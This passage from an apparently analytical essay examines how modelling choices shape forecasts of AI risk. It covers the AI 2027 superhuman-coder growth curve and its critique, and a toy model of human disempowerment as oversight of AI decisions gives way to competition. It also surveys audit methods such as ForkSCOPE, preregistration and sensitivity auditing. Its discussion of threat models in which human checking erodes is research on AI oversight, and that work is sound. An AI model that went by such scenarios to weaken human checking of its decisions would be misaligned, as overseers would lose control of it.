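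Unlike the chain model, the race model can also show how a delay changes the risk. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to solve alignment.

### The growth curve in AI 2027

In April 2025 a group of forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published a scenario called AI 2027. They supported it with a model of when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does all of a company's programming better, faster and more cheaply than its engineers. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of that model, much of it about the shape of one curve.

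The curve projects a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate (here 80%), measured by how long they take a person. The forecasters started from 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. In the exponential version, every doubling takes that long. In the version they called superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If $T$ is the first doubling time and $\alpha$ is the reduction, $n$ doublings take

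$$t = T\,\frac{1 - (1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}.$$

Solving for $n$ and doubling the initial horizon $H_0$ that many times gives

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at $t = T/\alpha$. With the forecasters' central values, this happens after 45 months.

| Months from the start | Exponential | Superexponential |
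|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

After a year the two curves are almost the same, and real measurements are too noisy to separate them. After three years they differ by a factor of about 150. (The full model also lets AI speed up AI research, which bends both curves further upwards.)

The initial horizon does not appear in $T/\alpha$, so it does not affect when the curve becomes infinite. A Reddit user reduced it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The original model also fixed $\alpha$ at 10% in every superexponential run, while drawing many less important parameters from wide distributions. The modeller who tried a thousand values of $b$ with a single cost curve made the same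 mistake.

Titotal then fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal also drew six curves, each with a plausible-sounding story. The forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs, so each curve gives two arrival dates.

| Assumption about growth | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
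|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast exponential growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates slowly | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

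These were projections from mid-2025, and the earliest dates have already passed. Titotal endorsed none of the curves and did not consider them equally likely. But the table is a small multiverse with two modelling choices. In 5 of its 12 specifications, a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027.

The forecasters said this part of the critique would have fitted well on their own blog. However, they defended the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more than their original weight of 45%. They argued mainly that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, so if AI reaches that point after a finite amount of progress, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some stage. They also argued that planning and correcting mistakes are skills that carry over between long tasks, so going from 1,000 years to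 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. In response to the point about 15 nanoseconds, they said that anyone who lowers the initial horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is.

These arguments support some kind of acceleration, but they don't establish when it starts or that each doubling takes 10% less time. Lifland's own rough estimates suggested that this curve accelerates too much at short horizons. He kept it because he hadn't found a better curve that was equally simple.

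The critique also led the forecasters to a bug in a different part of the model. They had estimated that AI was making research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrived. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of the two, $\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.1$. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the extra speed above 1, which gives $1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.9$. Fixing this delayed the median date by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, together with a few of the forecasters' own, moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029.

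The AI Futures Project's next model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), changed much more of the structure. With median settings, it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old superexponential version. The forecasters attributed the five-year difference to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
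| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay in the first row came from correcting an assumption the forecasters hadn't realised they were making. In the old model, doubling the research effort doubled the rate of progress indefinitely. The new model includes diminishing returns, so each further advance is harder to make. The AI Futures Project wrote that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new data had.

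The new model moved the date by five years but kept a superexponential curve, titotal's main target, as its central case. With Kokotajlo's settings, switching to a pure exponential delayed the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data brought the date forward to 2030. These figures date from December 2025.

### Which results survived

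None of these conclusions was simply true or false across all the variants, though some parts held up much better than others.

| Case | What held up | What changed | Assumption responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication among scientists | Less can help when the problem is hard and scientists switch readily | The general advice to communicate less | Nobody learns about a hypothesis they have abandoned |
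| Monetary policy | The effect of a surprise change in interest rates, in three models | The best policy rule | How the economy responds to other disturbances |
| Social cost of carbon | A wide range with very high values at the top | The average, which roughly doubled | Whether damage persists, among others |
| Farming | No exits if farmers settle for good enough | The number who leave, from zero to nearly 90% | How farmers treat risk, and whom they learn from |
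| AI catastrophe | A risk of several per cent | About a third of the estimate | Nothing else can happen first |
| AI 2027 | Arrival within about ten years on most of the curves | Arrival around 2027 | The shape of the growth curve and the returns to research |

In most of these cases, the assumption responsible concerns feedback, meaning how one period's result affects the next. Scientists who give up on a hypothesis stop producing evidence about it, fear spreads from farmers to their neighbours, a persistent loss of output reduces every later year's income, and better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A small difference in such a loop grows with time. Models of disempowerment consist largely of these loops, so there is reason to expect them to be at least as sensitive to such assumptions.

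The cases can't show how often structure matters in general, because researchers are more likely to re-examine a surprising result, and more likely to publish a variation that overturns it than one that leaves it unchanged. The cases also differ too much in the number of variants tried to be compared with one another.

They do suggest specific options to add to a multiverse. Kummerfeld and Zollman's scientists sometimes obtained evidence about an option they weren't pursuing, and the 24-specification example has no equivalent. Suppose that a fraction $m$ of unchecked decisions returns to human checking in each unit of time, whatever it costs, perhaps because firms audit themselves or an accident makes them cautious. The equation becomes

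$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,[\,p\,c(x) - l(x)\,] - mx.$$

Everything else stays the same, including the start at 0.1 and the threshold of 0.9.

| Rate of return to checking, $m$ | Specifications ending in disempowerment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9/24 |
| 0.08 | 6/24 |
| 0.16 | 2/24 |

Returning to checking at the highest rate, which is still modest, prevents disempowerment in seven of the nine original cases, including four of the six without an institutional penalty. The other two cases combine strong competition and no penalty with a constant or rising oversight cost.

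## Whether the list of choices can be drawn up without bias

Multiverse analysis was meant to stop modellers from picking a convenient model, but whoever lists the options can still steer the specification share, much as someone building a single model can steer its result. The table shows how the share in the 24-specification example changes when the modeller adds one defensible item to the list.

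| Addition to the list | Specifications | Ending in disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| Customers pay either nothing extra or a premium of 1.6 for a checked decision | 48 | 9 (19%) |
| Unchecked decisions return to checking at a rate of either 0 or 0.16 | 48 | 11 (23%) |
| Competition can also be very strong ($p = 3$) | 36 | 19 (53%) |

None of the original 24 results reflects the premium or the return to checking. Even an honest modeller could leave them out, because it is easy to overlook a mechanism one doesn't expect to matter.

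### Options taken from finished work

Published models are a convenient source of options because somebody has already defended each one, but models in the same field can share an omission. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) give an example from hydrology in *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing*. Global irrigation models treat farms' demand for water as a matter of physics and biology, and ignore farmers' practices, which strongly affect how much water they use. Even a complete list of the options in those models would leave out farmers' practices.

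Independent teams can produce a longer list, as the 73 teams in the immigration study did with their 1,261 different models. Someone then has to extract the options from all that work, usually by sorting it into categories fixed in advance. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that derives the categories from the work itself. A language model reads each analysis script and its written report, marks the lines of code that involve a decision, and merges different descriptions of the same action into one option. It then treats two options as rivals for the same choice if it judges that one competent analyst couldn't do both in a single script. A person settles the cases that the model can't.

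Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 204 analyses by AI agents and 19 by human teams, all testing whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. It found 317 choices with 777 options. Martin Bertran and two colleagues, who created the agents' analyses, had sorted the decisions with a fixed codebook, and about a third of the 1,120 items they extracted fitted none of its categories. ForkSCOPE recovered at least ten of the codebook's eleven main decision points. But the codebook lacked 60% of the most common decision points, including several that more than half of the analyses reached.

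The written reports alone revealed only about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code, so anyone who compiles options from papers without reading the code will miss many of them.

The tool's own list also varies between runs. Repeating the final grouping on the same input gave from about 281 to 317 choices. But when Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the list from scratch, all 40 choices that had come up in more than ten analyses reappeared. Human raters found that some entries combined two separate choices, such as which variables to include and how to transform them. The evidence comes from a single dataset, and all the agents used the same language model.

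To use ForkSCOPE on theory models, researchers would need a large collection of finished models, which doesn't exist for disempowerment. AI agents could write the models, but Bertran's group found that the agents' instructions and the choice of language model changed the results, even among sound analyses. The organiser should therefore vary both, and also recruit people from fields such as labour economics and public administration. Even then, ForkSCOPE can't find a mechanism that every author leaves out, because it won't appear in any model's code.

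The grouping test would also need to change, because a modeller can include two institutions at once, whereas an analyst can't both drop an outlier and keep it. For example, a country might have a fixed fine for unchecked decisions and a regulator that gets stricter as they spread. Under ForkSCOPE's test, the fixed, responsive and eroding penalties would become three separate yes-or-no choices. That gives eight combinations of penalties instead of four, and 48 specifications instead of 24. Because the penalties add up, none of the 24 new specifications ends in disempowerment, so the share that does falls from 38% to 19% even though no new mechanism has been added.

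### Opponents and preregistered lists

Another approach is to invite people who expect opposite conclusions to add options before anyone runs the code. This makes it harder for one side to steer the result, though the support for this approach is more argument than evidence. Lo Piano and colleagues expect a similar benefit when opposing parties audit each other's models, because each side has to engage with the other's evidence.

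Suppose a worried modeller adds very strong competition to the example and a sceptic adds the customer premium. The multiverse now has 72 specifications, of which 19 end in disempowerment. Although each side added one item, the share has fallen from 38% to 26%. This is partly because the customer premium, which is either present or absent, doubles the number of specifications, whereas a third level of competition increases it by only half. Letting each side add the same number of items therefore doesn't give them equal influence over the share.

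The opponents could avoid this problem by agreeing to report contested items separately. Disempowerment occurs in 19 of 36 specifications without the premium and in none with it. But opponents can also overlook the same thing, as two economists who disagree about regulation may both forget about elections.

A modeller who publicly registers the list and the outcome rule cannot change either one unnoticed after seeing the results. John Ioannidis proposed preregistration for mathematical models in 2022. According to *Mathematical models* (2024), he thinks it could build trust if modellers also state what would count as a successful prediction, when they may recalibrate the model, and how they will validate it. He also wants several teams or outside stakeholders to take part. The practice is "still a long way off", and registering a prediction means little if its time horizon is too long for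 anyone to check. A claim that people will permanently lose influence is similarly hard to check, but a modeller can still register the options and the definition of disempowerment.

Preregistration is weaker for models than for experiments. A psychologist can register a plan before the data exist, but a modeller can run the program privately and adjust the list before registering it. In the 24-specification example, the modeller can tell the outcome from the sign of the bracket without running anything. Registration shows that the list hasn't changed since a certain date, but not that its author wrote it without knowing the result. It is more useful when opponents help draw up the list, because each side can try to offset the other's attempts to steer the result before they register the final version.

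### Hunting for assumptions and trying to break results

Opponents tend to argue about assumptions that they already know they disagree on. *Sensitivity auditing*, which extends sensitivity analysis to a model's purpose and framing, is partly a way to find the others. It uses a checklist of seven questions:

- Is the model more elaborate than its purpose requires, or used beyond its intended range?
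- What does it assume, openly or tacitly?
- Has anyone understated or exaggerated the uncertainty in the inputs?
- Did the modellers look for sensitive assumptions before their critics did?
- Can outsiders inspect the model?
- Does it address the right question?
- Did the modellers carry out thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses?

Asking the second question is known as *assumption hunting*. In one case that Lo Piano and colleagues describe, a study of food supply projected that the world could use 438 million fewer hectares of farmland in 2050. The study did not account for the tendency of yields to fall as farming expands. The amount of land farmed today is uncertain by about 1,000 million hectares, more than twice the projected saving.

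Experts and stakeholders at a workshop also looked for the assumptions behind a calculation of the cost of a possible accident at a Belgian nuclear reactor. They found 30, picked out the six most critical steps in the calculation, and judged most of those steps too questionable to support a plausible estimate.

These cases show that outsiders can find assumptions the modellers left unstated. They don't show how many assumptions remain unfound, or that audited models turn out better than unaudited ones. Lo Piano and colleagues also drew largely on critiques they had published themselves. Whoever chooses the participants can influence what the participants find.

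The 24 specifications in the example may all assume that a person who checks a decision influences it. If checkers approve nearly everything an AI system proposes, people could lose their influence while every decision still counts as checked. Someone who checks such decisions for a living would probably notice this problem sooner than another modeller.

Istrate (2021), in *Models we Can Trust*, suggests trying to break a result. The modeller starts with a result that holds when simulated agents act in random order, then plays an adversary who tries to find an order that makes it fail. If the adversary succeeds, the modeller works out which feature caused the failure and restates the result so that it holds more widely.

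In Istrate's teaching example, agents can be in state A or state B, and each switches to A when its turn comes. If turns are random, all of them end up in A. An adversary can prevent this by never giving one agent a turn, so the restated result requires that every agent eventually gets one. Small mistakes also break the original claim. If each of 100 agents independently has a 1% chance of being in B at a given moment, the chance that all of them are in A is only about 37%.

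The same procedure works on the 24 specifications. With weak competition, none of the nine specifications with a penalty ends in disempowerment. An adversary who can choose the starting point could set the initial share of unchecked decisions to 80%, and the three specifications with an eroding penalty would then end in disempowerment. With a constant oversight cost, keeping the regulator idle for the first three units of time would also produce this result, because the share of unchecked decisions passes the tipping point after 2.9 units.

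A fixed or responsive penalty prevents disempowerment from any starting point below 100%, while an eroding penalty prevents it only if it takes effect before unchecked decisions reach a tipping point between 63% and 75%. This restated result, unlike the share of specifications, doesn't change when somebody adds near-duplicate options.

Istrate also proposes attacking the network that links the agents, but presents these proposals as research challenges, not a finished method. An adversary who may change anything can break any result, so people still have to agree on which attacks are defensible.

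### Searching for rules automatically

All of these methods depend on somebody thinking of a mechanism. Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, proposes having a computer search for one. Modellers start with a pattern and search for rules that produce it, rather than writing rules and seeing what pattern emerges. This addresses the difficulty that modellers can usually specify agents' rules in many different ways, which Vu, Probst and colleagues also point out in *Toward inverse generative social science using multi-objective genetic programming*.

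Chesney, Jaffer and Pasley (2024) explain the procedure in *Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest*. The program begins with random rules, such as "if the first attribute is larger than the second, take action 1". It runs a simulation with each rule and scores how closely the output matches real data. The better rules are more likely to survive, mutate or exchange parts. This cycle repeats for many generations, which can take weeks.

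The search can produce many different options. In a study of farmers' irrigation decisions, the ten best rules were quite different, and the only obvious way to choose between them was by how well they fitted the data. *Exploring social theory integration in agent-based modelling using multi-objective grammatical evolution* reports many alternative rules for a model of alcohol use, with different trade-offs, and recommends that experts judge their credibility.

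But the modeller still supplies the components of the rules and the permitted ways of combining them. In another study of alcohol use, these components came from an existing psychological theory. Chesney and colleagues regret that the search then cannot find concepts that researchers haven't already considered. A biased set of components will produce a biased set of rules, though probably a more varied one than a person would write.

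The search also can't identify the right rule, because infinitely many rules can produce the same pattern. Suppose the share of unchecked decisions levels off at two thirds. In the example, strong competition, a constant cost and a responsive penalty would produce this, since they make the bracket $2 - 3x$. A model with no penalty has the same bracket under strong competition if its net cost of checking is $1 - 1.5x$, since $2(1 - 1.5x) = 2 - 3x$. In that model, checking becomes profitable above two thirds because customers pay extra for human attention once it is scarce.

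The two models give the same value of $x$ at every moment, so data on $x$ can't distinguish them. But if competition doubles, the first bracket becomes $4 - 3x$ and every decision ends up unchecked, while the second becomes $4 - 6x$ and the share of unchecked decisions still levels off at two thirds.

Epstein accepts that a rule that produces a pattern is only a candidate explanation for it, and that researchers need further data or experiments to choose between candidates. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) makes the same point about simulations in which language models play the agents, and measures what happens when the experimenter intervenes on the proposed mechanism. Here, removing the penalty would distinguish the two models, because it would change the outcome only in the first.

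There are no data on disempowerment itself for a model to match. A modeller could instead specify an imagined pattern, such as human checking falling below 10% and never recovering, search for rules that lead to it, and add any plausible ones to the list. But the number of rules found would not show how likely the pattern is, because that number depends on which components the search uses and how long it runs.

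### What readers should demand in print

Readers can't be expected to notice what a list of choices leaves out. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) studied 48 people with some training in statistics. Each participant considered two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and stated their beliefs before and after seeing analyses of the data. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other they saw three or nine analyses, arranged as a specification curve.

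The experimenters measured how far people moved towards an extreme result, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. Seeing several analyses reduced this movement by about 0.28 and left people's final beliefs closer to the median of all nine analyses. People who saw several analyses also spent over two minutes longer on the task and found it more demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to add little, although the study was too small to be sure. When asked what they would try next, only six participants named a specific alternative.

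Part of the improvement comes from the study's design, because the single analysis was always an extreme one and the median isn't necessarily right. Experts compiled the list of alternatives, so the study shows how people use a list but not whether they can tell that it is incomplete. To test whether people notice omissions in disempowerment models, experimenters could explain each equation in plain words, leave out a known mechanism such as the customer premium, and count how many participants ask for it.

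Readers should demand the modeller's full list of choices, with a reason for each option and the name of whoever proposed it. The list should also include the assumptions that all the specifications share.

Readers should also demand a list of the options the modeller rejected, with reasons, so that critics can see what is missing and how much it matters. For example, the modeller might write that they left out the customer premium because no price data exist, and that including it would lower the share from 38% to 19%.

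Finally, readers need code that they can change. Lo Piano and colleagues found that the published code for global irrigation models rarely had comments, and the repositories had no user manual. A model of childhood obesity was privately owned and closed to outside scrutiny. Lo Piano and colleagues want properly commented source code to become mandatory.

The code for a multiverse should also keep each option separate, so that adding one doesn't require rewriting the rest. A reader who thinks oversight cost falls as $1.5/(1+x)$ should be able to add that curve as a fourth cost option, rerun the 24-specification example, and find that 13 of 32 specifications now end in disempowerment.
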